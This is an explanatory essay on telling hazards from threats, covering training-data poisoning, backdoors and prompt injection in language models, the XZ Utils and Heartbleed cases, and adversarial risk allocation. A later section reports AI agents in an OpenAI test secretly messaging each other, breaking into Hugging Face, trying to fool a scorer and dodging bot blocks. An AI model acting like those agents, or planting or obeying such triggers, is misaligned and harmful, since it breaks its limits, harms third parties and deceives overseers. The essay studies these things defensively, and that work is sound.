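# Threats, Hazards and Poisoned Training Data: Assessing Danger That Someone Intends

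## What hazards, threats and poisoned training data are

Safety engineering studies how systems cause harm and how to design and run them so that they cause less of it. It distinguishes a hazard, which is any source of danger, from a threat, which is a hazard with hostile intent behind it. A frozen puddle on a bend in the road is a hazard, while a man who waters the bend on a cold night to make a particular car skid is a threat. The ice may be identical, but the man can choose when and where to make it, and he can try again if the car stays on the road.

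Training-data poisoning is a threat specific to artificial intelligence. An AI model learns its behaviour from a large collection of text, images or other records, so a person who adds to or alters those records can change how the finished model behaves. The change may be hard to notice, because the model can work normally until its input contains a particular word or pattern.

### Failure modes, hazards, exposure and vulnerability

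A failure mode is a specific way in which a system can fail. *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, a textbook by Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, gives the examples of a flat tyre that stops a car from driving properly and a lost connection that drops a video call. The dropped call hurts nobody, so a failure mode need not be dangerous. A danger can also exist without any system failing, as when broken glass on a kitchen floor could cut someone's foot. If a valve leaks flammable fluid, the leak is a failure mode of the valve and the fluid is a hazard.

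A hazard poses a risk only if something is exposed to it. In Hendrycks's example, a shark puts nobody at risk while everyone stays out of the water. Exposure is the extent to which people, property or systems come into contact with the hazard. Exposure to a wet floor rises with the number of people who cross it and the time it stays wet.

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) defines vulnerability as susceptibility to the damaging effects of a hazard, or any factor or process that increases that susceptibility. For example, brittle bones make a person more likely to break a hip after slipping on a floor. In computer security, the word more often means a defect in the system, such as a program that its owner never updated. Both usages describe a weakness that makes harm more likely or worse, and poisoning involves both kinds.

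It is useful to keep these terms apart because each points to a different remedy. For icy roads, *Risk Decomposition*, a page of review questions on the textbook's website, lists grit on the road to lower the hazard, fewer journeys to lower exposure, and seatbelts and other safety features to lower vulnerability. Hendrycks and Mazeika apply the same scheme to a data leak through an outside contractor. A company can work with contractors it has better reason to trust (less hazard), keep them out of the rooms where it stores sensitive data (less exposure), or encrypt the data so that a stolen copy is unreadable (less vulnerability). Unlike ice on a road, the hazard in this example is partly other people's conduct, and the company reduces it by dealing with different people.

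The AI examples in the textbook are more abstract. Pursuing the wrong goal is a failure mode for an AI. A rapidly changing environment is a hazard, because a model may behave unpredictably in conditions unlike those of its training. Both can occur without anyone intending them.

### Two wordings of "threat"

In 2022, Hendrycks and Mazeika defined a threat as "a hazard with intent to exploit a vulnerability". Hendrycks's later textbook defines it as "a hazard with malicious or adversarial intent". The later definition omits the vulnerability and specifies the kind of intent, and both changes matter to an assessor.

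The first difference between the two definitions concerns vulnerability. A man who hates a company but has found no way to hurt it is already a threat under the textbook's wording, because he intends harm. Under the 2022 wording this is arguable, since he may mean to exploit any weakness he finds but has no particular one in mind. An assessor needs to list both the company's weak points and the people who might wish it harm, because neither list is much use without the other. Assessors who work from the 2022 wording will tend to start with the weak points, and those who work from the textbook will tend to start with the people.

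"Malicious" describes someone who wants to do harm, while "adversarial" is wider and covers anyone whose aims run against those of the people who own or rely on the system. A thief who copies a customer database wants money, and might be content if no customer suffered. Two firms bidding for the same contract are adversaries without malice, and so are red teams, testers who attack a system on its owner's behalf. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes red teaming as structured testing, often by adversarial methods, to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system. Read literally, the 2022 wording would make these testers a threat whenever they set out to exploit the flaws they find, and "adversarial" does not clearly exclude them either.

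After giving the textbook's definition, Hendrycks explains that an individual who is deliberately trying to cause harm presents a threat. This explanation is narrower than the definition. It rightly excludes the red team, but read strictly, it also excludes a thief who is indifferent to the damage, which Hendrycks cannot have intended. A workable reading is that a threat is someone who deliberately acts against the people at risk and either wants the harm or accepts it in order to get something else.

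Writers use the word "threat" differently. Haugen and Rausand, in *Risk Assessment*, apply it to anything that might exploit a vulnerability, while Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, reserves it for the security field. Even Hendrycks is not consistent. A few pages after the definition, he calls proxy gaming a "threat", although proxy gaming is a model's over-optimisation of an imperfect stand-in for what people want, which can happen without anyone intending it.

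The textbook gives three examples of threats. One is a hacker who tries to exploit a weakness in a system to obtain sensitive data, which fits both wordings of the definition. Another is a hostile nation that gains more sophisticated weapons. That nation may not yet have identified a vulnerability, so this example fits the textbook's wording better than the earlier one. The nation's intent makes this a threat, since the same weapons held by an ally would be only a hazard. The third is someone who deliberately contaminates training data to hide functionality in an AI that causes it to make incorrect and potentially harmful decisions.

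### How a model learns, and what a backdoor is

A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and a fixed procedure that uses them to turn an input into an output. Before training, the parameters are close to random and the output is gibberish. To train a language model, a developer runs a program that repeatedly gives the model a stretch of text and has it predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. The program compares each prediction with the actual next token and shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction.

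No single shift in the parameters matters much, but the shifts accumulate over an enormous amount of text to produce the model's behaviour. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters may need 11 trillion tokens of training data. Developers cannot write or read that much text themselves, so they collect it from a wide range of sources on the internet. They filter what they collect, but every document that passes the filter shifts the parameters in the same way, whoever wrote it and for whatever purpose.

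This first and largest stage is pretraining. It produces a model that can continue almost any text fluently and has absorbed a great deal about the world, but is not yet much of an assistant. Post-training turns it into one. For InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, people wrote examples of ideal assistant responses, and OpenAI trained the model further to imitate them, which is called supervised fine-tuning. People then compared alternative outputs, and OpenAI used those comparisons to train a separate reward model to predict which output a person would prefer. Finally, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to adjust the main model to produce outputs that the reward model scored highly.

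Vassilev and colleagues describe the pretraining data in this pipeline as plentiful and of low quality, and the human-written data as scarce and of high quality. They note that poisoning can also affect the stages that use human-written data, for which developers may gather examples and preferences from many people. These later stages are becoming more important, because improvements in capability come increasingly from post-training, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a press account of the international scientific report of that name.

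A backdoor, or trojan, is behaviour hidden in a model that appears only when a trigger is present, such as a word, a visual pattern or a circumstance. Vassilev and colleagues give the example of an image classifier that returns a label the adversary chose whenever the picture contains a square of white pixels. In a language model, the trigger might be a phrase that switches off the developer's restrictions. The model learns the link between trigger and behaviour much as it learns any other association in its training data.

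A backdoor is hard to defend against because the modification is difficult to detect and the trigger has to be rare in normal use. A common trigger would degrade the model's ordinary performance and make users suspicious. Ordinary tests are therefore unlikely to contain the trigger, so good results on them are weak evidence that a model has no backdoor.

Data poisoning and backdoors often occur together, but either can occur without the other. An adversary can poison data without using a trigger, for example to make a model worse at everything or to change its answer on a few chosen inputs. He can also plant a backdoor without touching anybody's data, by training a model himself and offering it to others to build on. Vassilev and colleagues call this model poisoning.

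### Poisoning and prompt injection

People easily confuse poisoning with prompt injection, because in both an adversary plants text for a model to process. Poisoning changes the model's parameters during training, while prompt injection affects a model already in use without changing its parameters.

Prompt injection works because a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel. A developer writes a standing instruction, such as to summarise documents for a finance department, and the software joins it to material from the user or outside sources. If that material contains instructions, the model may follow them. In direct prompt injection, the user types the hostile text. In indirect prompt injection, the adversary leaves it in a web page or file that the model will read, and the user may not know it is there.

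The same web page could be used for either attack. If a developer collects it for a training set, it is a poisoned sample and contributes to the parameters of a model that people may use for years. If an assistant opens it while answering a question, it is an injection and affects the tasks that its text gets into. The two attacks therefore need different remedies. Deleting the page stops assistants from opening it later, but it does not change a model that has already trained on it.

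Prompt injection is no less serious a problem than poisoning. ekr (2026), in a working draft on AI security policy, writes that an AI system's behaviour becomes untrustworthy whenever it takes in material from a third party, and that nobody knows how to secure such systems completely. The two problems can also look alike from outside. A backdoor stays inactive until its trigger appears in an input, so an investigator who sees only a strange response to a strange phrase cannot tell whether the phrase carried an instruction or activated a behaviour that was already there. People add to the confusion when they use "poisoning" for documents planted in a database that a model consults while it runs. Such documents do not change the model's parameters, so by the distinction drawn here they belong with prompt injection.

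### The terms in the poisoning case

In training-data poisoning, the threat is the person who intends harm. The poisoned sample is the means, and it may look like an ordinary document. The same document need not be part of a threat when someone uses it without that intent. For example, Anthropic, working with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, put 250 malicious documents into pretraining data and gave models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters simple, low-stakes backdoors. They used an adversary's method in an experiment, with no intent to cause harm.

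The case involves two vulnerabilities. The first is the developer's practice of collecting training material from sources that outsiders can edit. The adversary exploits this weakness, so the case fits both the 2022 wording and the textbook's. The attack then creates a second weakness inside the model, which Davies and Gal (2025) describe as a "backdoor" vulnerability in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a summary of the same experiments. The failure mode is whatever the model does when the trigger appears, such as recommending insecure code to a programmer.

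Exposure also changes once a model is in use. During training, it depends on how much of the data comes from places the adversary can reach. After that, it depends on how many people and products rely on the model, which can be a large number because many companies build their applications on a few general-purpose models. Their customers may be exposed to a backdoor in a model they have never heard of.

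A backdoor planted through poisoned training data stays in the model even if the person who planted it loses interest, goes to prison or forgets the trigger. Further training by the model's later owners does not reliably remove it, since Vassilev and colleagues report research in which backdoors persisted through both fine-tuning and additional safety training. If nobody intends harm any more, the backdoored model is strictly a hazard, which somebody might set off by accident. If a stranger then discovers the trigger and intends to use it, there is a threat again, even though the stranger had no part in poisoning the data. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) separates the two fields by intent, assigning unintended harm to safety and malicious actors to security. A poisoned model can therefore move from either field to the other without any change to its parameters.

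## How to decide whether a danger is a threat

An assessor can decide whether a danger is a threat by asking four questions. Is there an agent behind it, meaning a person, group or state that chooses what to do? Does the agent want the harm, or want something it cannot get without causing the harm? Can the agent act? Is there a weakness it can use?

A danger is not a threat if nobody is behind it, or if the person behind it is only careless. Hendrycks's definition requires only agency and intent, but some official bodies also require capability. CIPedia's *Threat*, a wiki page that collects official definitions, includes one from the International Atomic Energy Agency that requires "motivation, intention and capability to commit a malicious act", and one from the United Kingdom that requires both intent and capacity. By that standard, a man who hates a company but cannot hurt it is not yet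 a threat. An assessor can use either standard if she records which requirement was not met, because a man who lacks the means today may hire somebody next week who has them.

Intent is the hardest of these to establish. A useful test is to ask what the agent would do if a defence worked. It will look for a way round the defence if its plan depends on the harm, but not if the harm is a by-product. The database thief may wish the customers no ill, but he cannot have the data without stealing it, so if the company moves its database to another server, he goes looking for it. A haulage firm whose lorries wake a village at five every morning also knows that it is doing harm and carries on, but it doesn't need the villagers to lose sleep, so it is content if they put in double glazing.

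### Heartbleed and XZ Utils

Heartbleed was a flaw in OpenSSL, free software that a large share of the world's websites used to encrypt their traffic. A programmer had left out a check, so a server could send parts of its memory, possibly including passwords, to an outsider. He later said he had overlooked it. Nobody had intended the flaw, so on its own it was a hazard, or in computer security terms, a vulnerability.

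In April 2014, days after the OpenSSL flaw became public, an intruder used it to take taxpayers' social insurance numbers from the Canada Revenue Agency. The answer to every question was then "yes". There was an agent, he wanted the numbers, he was able to get them, and the revenue agency's servers still had the flaw. The intruder was therefore a threat, though the flaw he used was still a programmer's mistake. The intruder and the flaw needed different remedies. Installing the corrected version of OpenSSL fixed the flaw but left the intruder free to try something else, and arresting him would have left the servers open to other intruders.

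Somebody planted the weakness in XZ Utils, a set of free compression tools that comes with most versions of Linux. A contributor using the name Jia Tan did useful work on the project for more than two years and won the trust of the volunteer who maintained it. The contributor then hid code in early 2024 releases that would have let whoever held a secret key take control of affected computers. Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, found the code in March 2024 while investigating why logins on his machine were slightly slow. The releases had not yet reached most users.

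An assessor who began by listing faults in the XZ code would have found no backdoor for the first two years, because the contributor had not yet planted one. The weakness during that time was that one overstretched volunteer ran the project and had good reason to welcome help. An assessor who began by asking who might want access to the world's Linux machines, and how they might get it, would have been more likely to notice this weakness. She would still have had no reason to suspect this particular contributor, who outwardly behaved like a good colleague. An attacker could use the same patient approach on training data that outsiders can edit.

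Mistaking a threat for an accident, or an accident for a threat, would have done harm in these cases. If Freund had taken the slow logins for an ordinary bug and the project had only fixed the delay, the contributor would have kept the right to publish the next release and learned to hide the code better. If the authorities had taken the Heartbleed programmer for a saboteur, they would have wronged a man who had given his work away. Other volunteers would then have had a reason to stop contributing or to hide errors that assessors need to hear about.

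### Inferring intent from weapons

In Hendrycks's example of a hostile nation that acquires better weapons, we are told that the nation is hostile. A real assessor can often see some or all of the weapons but has to work out whether the nation has any hostile intent.

In 1958, the political scientist J. David Singer expressed the judgement as a formula:

perceived threat = estimated capability × estimated intent

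Because the two terms multiply, the perceived threat is zero if either term is zero. British governments do not worry about French nuclear weapons, because they judge the intent to use them against Britain to be close to zero, even though the capability is enormous. A country that hates its neighbour but has no army also causes little worry. Intent has no unit, so the formula cannot produce an actual number, but it shows how the two judgements combine. It describes only perceived threat, since both terms are estimates and an observer can get either one wrong.

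The estimates also influence each other, which the formula does not show. Suppose an analyst has so little other evidence about a neighbouring state that she infers its intent from its arsenal. If she estimates its capability as *C* and its intent as *kC*, for some constant *k*, the perceived threat is *C* × *kC*, or *kC*². If the neighbour doubles its arsenal, the threat she perceives quadruples. The neighbour may have bought the weapons because it feared her country, and her own government will now buy more.

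Robert Jervis, another political scientist, analysed this trap in 1978. It is usually called the security dilemma, in which many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. He argued that its severity depends on two conditions. The first is whether attacking is easier than defending, because if it is, even a peaceful state has a reason to strike first. The second is whether observers can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. If they can, a state that wants only to be left alone can buy fortifications instead of tanks, and its purchases become evidence about its intent. Otherwise, peaceful and aggressive states buy the same weapons, and an assessor learns very little about intent by counting them.

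The Iraq war shows the opposite case, in which intent outlasted capability. In March 2003 the United States, Britain and their allies invaded Iraq, saying that Saddam Hussein's government held chemical and biological weapons and was trying to build nuclear ones. The Iraq Survey Group, which the coalition sent to find the weapons, reported in 2004 that it had found no stockpiles. It concluded that Iraq had abandoned its nuclear programme in 1991 and that its ability to restart one had decayed since. It also concluded that Saddam wanted to recover these weapons once international sanctions ended, and that his main concern was Iran.

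The governments had greatly overestimated Saddam's capability, but they were partly right about his intent. He had used chemical weapons in the 1980s and obstructed inspectors in the 1990s, so it was natural to reason that he must have something to hide. The analysts of 2002 inferred capability partly from intent, which is the reverse of what an analyst does in an arms race.

They were also vague about what was intended. Wanting to own a weapon some day, wanting to frighten Iran with it and wanting to use it against the United States are separate intentions, and evidence of one is weak evidence of another. An assessor's answer of "hostile intent: yes" is incomplete unless it states what the agent intends to do, to whom and under what conditions.

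That error led to a war that killed thousands of coalition soldiers and far more Iraqis. If the weapons had existed and the governments had dismissed the reports, Saddam could have used them against whomever he chose, at a time that suited him. Military planners often prefer to judge by capability, because building an army takes years and leaves traces, whereas a leader can change his mind overnight. That rule is reasonable for deciding what to prepare for but bad for deciding who is a threat, because it treats every well-armed neighbour as an enemy and worsens the dilemma that Jervis described.

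### Definitions that do not require intent

Many organisations use "threat" for dangers that nobody intends. Two Guatemalan definitions collected by CIPedia show how much the meaning depends on the user's job. The national security plan defines an *amenaza* (threat) as a combination of capability and hostile will, while the plan for the cold season uses the same word for destructive events of natural or human origin. CIPedia's editors remark that definitions of "threat" and "hazard" are so similar that there may be no need to distinguish the terms.

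The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses "threat" broadly in Special Publication 800-30, its guide to risk assessment. It counts adversaries as sources of threat, along with accidental, structural and environmental sources such as a clerk's slip, a worn-out disk and a flood. This is useful because a payroll manager has to pay people on time whether the danger is a criminal or a burst pipe, and a single list makes it less likely that everyone will assume somebody else is dealing with the pipe. But the guide has assessors rate capability, intent and targeting for an adversary, and the range of effects for the other sources. NIST therefore keeps the distinction between hazard and threat under different names, and an assessor still has to ask about intent before choosing a scale.

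FAIR (Factor Analysis of Information Risk), a method for putting figures on cyber risk, goes further. The FAIR Institute's *Who (or What) Is Really a “Cyber Threat”* defines a threat as anything that can act against an asset in a way that results in loss, "whether sentient or not". That includes tornadoes and viruses that spread by themselves, in computers or in people. The definition is meant to separate whatever does the damage from its methods and results. Ransomware is a method and a data breach is a result, so neither belongs beside "criminals" in a list of threats. This distinction improves on ordinary usage, and the definition also lets FAIR analysts use the same calculation for hurricanes and hackers. They estimate how often a threat will act against an asset in a year and what percentage of those events will cause a loss. If 20 events are likely and 5 per cent succeed, they expect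 one loss a year.

FAIR's method is convenient because it treats the frequency of attack as a fact about the world, like the frequency of hurricanes. But a hacker may prefer a company because its password is weak, whereas a hurricane does not come more often because a factory's roof is weak, so the calculation has to allow for the hacker's choice. FAIR's list is also inconsistent. The FAIR Institute describes AI as a tool of threats, which will not be a threat itself until it "independently decides" to act against organisations. Yet the institute counts a computer virus as a threat even though a virus makes no decisions, so by the same standard AI that acts without deciding to should count as well.

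The US Department of Homeland Security's definition is broader still. Its 2010 *Risk Lexicon*, as given in FEMA's *Definitions*, defines a threat as a natural or man-made occurrence, individual, entity or action that "has or indicates the potential to harm" life, property and other things of value. The best argument for this definition is that a city needs the same ambulances, generators and shelters after a bomb as after a gas explosion, so emergency planners would waste money if they prepared for each separately. But this argument applies only once the explosion has happened. Before a bombing, the police can watch the bomber, arrest him or persuade him to give up, and these measures can't prevent a gas explosion caused by a corroded pipe. The lexicon therefore suits people who respond to disasters better than people who try to prevent attacks. The second group needs to distinguish deliberate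 dangers from others, so they would have to write "deliberate threat" wherever Hendrycks writes "threat".

William Young and Nancy Leveson raised a deeper objection in 2014, arguing that designers of secure systems should begin with the losses they need to prevent, whatever the cause. Designers who begin with threats have to guess what adversaries will do, and adversaries can read the same lists of known attacks and do something else. Designers know much more about their own systems, so they can decide which losses would be unacceptable, work out which system states could lead to them, and design controls to prevent those states. Safety engineers have long worked this way, and Young and Leveson saw no reason why security should be different.

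The XZ Utils case supports their approach. No list of threats would have included a helpful contributor called Jia Tan. A rule that a second person must check everything in a release before it is published doesn't depend on such a list, and it guards against careless colleagues as well as treacherous ones. Khlaaf reaches a similar view for AI. She argues that a safety assessment can often include threat analysis, since a threat can be considered a type of hazard, and that the threat analysis can then inform the larger assessment.

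Intent matters again when the designer asks whether a control will work. A second reader catches a fair share of honest mistakes because nobody arranged them to get past the reader. A saboteur learns who will check the code and what they tend to skip, then writes the flaw to get past them, so a control that catches nine accidents in ten may catch no sabotage. Intent also matters after a loss, because a saboteur who planted one flaw may have planted several. Young and Leveson are right about where a design should begin, but the designer still needs to know whether each control has to withstand accidents or an opponent. The best reason to keep the narrow definition is that it marks this difference.

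### Whether an AI agent can be a threat

In July 2026, AI agents broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, and no human had told them to. An AI agent is a model that takes a series of actions on a computer to complete a task. OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, in which each agent has to break into a practice program through one specified flaw. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report for the AI evaluation organisation METR, found that roughly 1,200 agents had discovered a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI meant to keep them isolated. About 700 of them then took part in the attack.

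The agents had clear instructions to use only the specified flaw. But in an estimated 30 to 40 per cent of the practice programs, that flaw cannot be used to break in, so an agent with one of these tasks could pass only by cheating. Within hours, the agents had a general method of producing correct answers. Their written reasoning shows that they expected an automated scorer to check how they had obtained the answers. OpenAI had not set up any such check, but the agents put much of their joint effort into finding ways to fool the scorer.

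The questions about capability and weakness are easy to answer here because the agents got in, but agency and intent are harder to judge. Models of this type write out reasoning before they act, and Wijk and colleagues used another AI system to sort the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It tagged information about the scorer or access to it as a goal for 97 of them, solutions or records of earlier attempts for 89, and helping other agents for 21. Many had noted that Hugging Face was outside their task. One of these continued: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

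Some agents also showed restraint during the break-in. One described the activity as malicious and stayed out of it. Another chose on ethical grounds not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines, but kept using credentials it had no right to. A third asked the others whether it should email the owner of a private dataset to request access, and dropped the idea when another agent objected that this would be social engineering, or manipulating people into giving up access. This restraint suggests that the agents, unlike a tornado, were choosing among possible actions by some standard.

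Wijk and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses in this evidence. They had no time to check in detail how the motives were sorted. GPT-5.6 Sol, which did the sorting, was one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. About 7 per cent of the records contained entries that agents had falsified, although those the investigators found were small tests. The agents had also received requests from one another, which they may have treated as instructions. Finally, the reasoning a model writes down may not be what caused its next action.

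The people closest to the case got the motive wrong at first. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* relayed OpenAI's early account that the agents broke in to steal solutions. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) writes that she expected the same when she began the investigation. In the later analysis, the main motive was understanding the scorer for about 60 of the 100 agents, and finding solutions or other agents' records for about 30. A defender who relied on the early account might have concluded that restricting access to the answers would remove the incentive, but the agents could already produce the answers themselves.

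A system can act with intent even if it is only trying to complete its task. A reader who commented on Cotra's post doubted that "rogue agency" was the right description, and suggested that the system may have been just trying very hard to complete its task, with sending messages, hiding information and influencing the evaluator as useful ways to do that. This may well be true, but a salesman who forges signatures to meet an impossible target is also trying very hard to complete his task. Although his employer set the target, he chose to forge the signatures, and his customers need protection from him even if he bears them no grudge.

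Much of the disagreement comes from using "intent" in two senses. In a thin sense, a system intends an outcome if it represents that outcome, chooses actions because they lead to it, and switches to other actions when the first ones are blocked. In a richer sense, the system must also care about the outcome and be answerable for it. The report gives considerable evidence of intent in the thin sense. When Hugging Face rejected some of the agents' requests as coming from bots, agents began looking for ways around the problem, as the thief does when the database moves. The report does not establish intent in the richer sense, but an assessor who wants to know what the agents will do next does not need it.

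In the thin sense, these agents were a threat to Hugging Face. They were adversarial, because they pursued an aim that required breaking into the company's systems, and many of them had recorded that this was outside their task. Nothing in the report suggests that they wished the company harm, so they should not be called malicious. Under the FAIR Institute's test, the answer depends on how strictly "independently" is read, since people set the goal and the agents chose how to pursue it. OpenAI's staff were not the adversary, because they had ordered an exercise against practice programs. For them, the event was also a failure mode, in which a model pursued its goal by means they had ruled out.

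The label has practical consequences. Hugging Face had to respond much as it would to human intruders, by cutting off access and expecting further attempts. But nobody can prosecute a model, and it is unclear what would deter one. However, the developer can retrain the model, change its instructions or switch it off, none of which is possible with a human intruder.

For AI systems, Hendrycks writes that "capabilities and propensities must be assessed". Propensity, meaning how readily a system will try to do something under given conditions, may be a better word than intent for what an assessor can measure. Of the 533 agents that had been active on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90 per cent soon joined in, some perhaps only briefly. That is a high propensity under these conditions, in which tasks were often impossible and hundreds of other agents were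 already taking part. A laboratory can run the same model thousands of times and change one condition at a time, whereas nobody could rerun 2003 to see what Saddam would do if Iraq had a different neighbour. Wijk and colleagues could not run such tests on the model behind about 95 per cent of the attackers, because OpenAI had deactivated it. The agreed scope of their investigation also excluded whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

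## How to estimate a risk when its source can choose

Once an assessor knows whether she faces a hazard or a threat, she has to estimate how much harm to expect from it. Safety engineers start from what Hendrycks calls the classic formulation of risk:

risk = Σ P(hazard) × severity(hazard)

*P* is the probability that a hazard leads to an accident, severity is the harm the accident would do, and Σ means that the assessor adds up the products for all the hazards. A volcano that erupts often in an empty region is a small risk, and so is a dormant volcano beside a city. A longer version adds the exposure and vulnerability described earlier:

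risk = Σ P(*h*) × severity(*h*) × exposure(*h*) × vulnerability(*h*)

For a slippery floor, *P* is the chance that someone crossing it will fall, and severity depends on whether the floor is marble or carpet. PreventionWeb's *Disaster risk*, a page for disaster planners, has three factors because it combines probability and severity into a single "hazard" term. Hendrycks also suggests dividing the result by the ability to cope, meaning the capacity to recover afterwards. He uses the longer equation to show that reducing any factor reduces the risk, and that reducing one to zero removes it. He does not offer it as rigorous mathematics.

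Hendrycks adds up the risks of independent hazards. This works for an icy road because gritting one bend does not make the next more slippery. An adversary's options are not independent, because an adversary who finds one target well protected can go to another. The probability of harm at each target therefore depends on what the defender has done at all of them.

The difference is easier to see in symbols. Let *d* stand for the defences, *Lᵢ*(*d*) for the loss if something strikes target *i*, and *Pᵢ* for the probability that it does. For a storm, the expected loss is

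Σ *Pᵢ* × *Lᵢ*(*d*)

and the defences affect only the losses. Now suppose that an adversary attacks with probability *q*, can see the defences, and wants to do as much damage as possible. He picks the target with the largest remaining loss, so the expected loss is

*q* × max *Lᵢ*(*d*)

A defender who reduces the loss anywhere else gains nothing.

Measures of reliability have the same weakness. Engineers often count a system's "nines". A system that gets 99.99 per cent of its decisions right has four nines, and on average makes one mistake in 10,000 decisions. But that average describes ordinary use, and an adversary who knows which input causes the mistake can produce it on the first attempt. This is also why random testing is a poor way to find a backdoor's trigger.

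### Two sites, a storm and an attacker

This example uses invented numbers. Site A would lose 100 if something struck it, and site B would lose 60. Their owner has ten units of protection, and each unit reduces the loss by 5 at A or by 4 at B.

Suppose the danger is a storm that strikes A with probability 0.1 or B with probability 0.3. A unit of protection saves 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 on average at A, and 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 at B. Every unit saves more at B, so the owner puts all ten there. The loss at B falls to 20, and the expected loss is 0.1 × 100 + 0.3 × 20 = 16.

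Now suppose the danger is an attacker. He strikes with probability 0.4, the same as the storm's total probability, but he chooses the site. He sees that A is unprotected and hits it, so the expected loss is 0.4 × 100 = 40, the same as if the owner had no protection.

She can do better by making the two sites equally attractive to the attacker. If she puts *x* units into A and the rest into B, A would lose 100 − 5*x* if attacked and B would lose 60 − 4(10 − *x*). These are equal when *x* is about 8.89, which leaves 1.11 units for B. Either site would then lose 55.6, and the expected loss is 0.4 × 55.6 = 22.2. If she moved protection from one site to the other, the attacker would hit the site she had weakened.

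| Plan | Loss if A is struck | Loss if B is struck | Expected loss, storm | Expected loss, attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 100 | 60 | 28 | 40 |
| All ten units at B | 100 | 20 | 16 | 40 |
| All ten units at A | 50 | 60 | 23 | 24 |
| In proportion to possible loss | 68.8 | 45 | 20.4 | 27.5 |
| Levelled | 55.6 | 55.6 | 22.2 | 22.2 |

Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009), in *Nature plays with dice*, solved the general problem for cases like this one, in which each extra unit of protection does as much good as the last. The best policy against chance is to concentrate resources on the sites where they have the most effect, while the best policy against an adversary is to spread them so as to reduce the damage at the most vulnerable sites. The common practice of allocating resources in proportion follows neither policy, and in this example it does worse than concentration against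 a storm and worse than levelling against an attacker. If protection had diminishing returns, the best policy against chance would concentrate resources less. For example, if the first few units at B did most of the good, some of the others would be better placed at A even against a storm.

Another advantage of levelling is that the owner doesn't need to know what the attacker wants. An attacker with a grudge against B will hit B, but the loss will still be 55.6. The expected loss from the storm is also 22.2, because the damage is now the same wherever it strikes.

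If the danger is a storm, levelling increases the owner's expected loss by 6.2. Whether she should level depends on the probability *r* that she faces an attacker rather than a storm. Concentrating on B gives an expected loss of 16 + 24*r*, and levelling gives 22.2 whatever *r* is. Levelling is better once *r* exceeds about 0.26, so it can be the better choice even if she thinks the danger is probably a storm.

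### The dispute over terrorism risk

After the attacks of September 2001, the US Department of Homeland Security adopted probabilistic risk assessment, which engineers had developed for systems such as nuclear reactors. The department's formula for terrorism risk multiplied threat (the probability of an attack), vulnerability (the probability that an attack succeeds if it occurs) and consequence (the consequences of a successful attack).

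Ezell, Bennett and colleagues defended this approach in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (2010). They argued that expected loss is a useful first indicator of terrorism risk, and that every probability depends on what the assessor currently knows, so in this respect an attack is no different from a flood or a faulty pump. This is a reasonable position. People estimate the chance that a rival firm will cut its prices, and they consider the estimate meaningful even though the rival chooses what to charge.

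Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, replied that attackers can use information that the assessor lacks, and even the assessment itself. Suppose that experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. An attacker who learns the ranking avoids the top two, because the defender may have prepared for them, and the bottom two, because they look too hard. He carries out the third, so the two attacks ranked most likely have no chance of happening. Another attacker, unsure of his own judgement, might choose whichever attack the experts think most likely to succeed. The ranking would then be accurate only because he followed it, and a ranking drawn by lot would have been just as accurate.

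Keeping the assessment secret does not solve the problem. In another of Brown and Cox's examples, attack A has a 30 per cent chance of success and attack B has 60 per cent. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can reduce the deaths from one of the attacks to 100,000, or from each of them to 200,000. A conventional analyst predicts that the attacker will choose B, since it is more likely to succeed, and recommends defending only against B.

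But suppose the attacker can find out beforehand whether B would work. There is a 60 per cent chance that he learns B would work and uses it, and a 40 per cent chance that he learns it would fail and tries A instead. Defending only against B then saves 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 lives on average. Defending against both saves 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000. The analyst's figures for the two attacks were correct, but she recommended the worse plan because she left out what the attacker could learn.

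Records of past attacks can mislead for a similar reason. Brown and Cox imagine a defender whose records show that 46 per cent of type A attacks succeeded and only 11 per cent of type B attacks. She would naturally strengthen her defences against type A. The attackers know that they sent nearly all their elite members on type A attacks and nearly all their ordinary members on type B:

| Attackers | Type A successes | Type B successes |
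|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

For either group, type B is about twice as likely to succeed as type A. If the defender makes type A harder and the attackers switch to type B, their success rate will roughly double. The 11 per cent was accurate for past attacks, but it mainly reflected who had carried them out.

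In a published letter, Ezell objected that intelligence analysts do consider what terrorists know when they estimate the probability of an attack, and that toy examples do not show that other methods would work on real problems. Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, replied that analysts cannot account for knowledge they lack, and that one small counterexample can refute a general claim. They also cited Philip Tetlock's research on expert political judgement as evidence that expert forecasts of such events are slightly less useful than random guesses.

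Brown and Cox have the stronger argument about the formula, but they have not shown that probabilities are useless against an adversary. An analyst who does not know whether the attacker can investigate B can still assign a probability to each possibility, work out what the attacker would do in each case, and combine the results. Brown and Cox accept that an attacker's future information can be modelled, but object that the formula leaves it out. Their counterexamples show that using the formula can lead to bad decisions, but not how often it does. The mistake they identify is settling on a probability of attack before choosing the defences.

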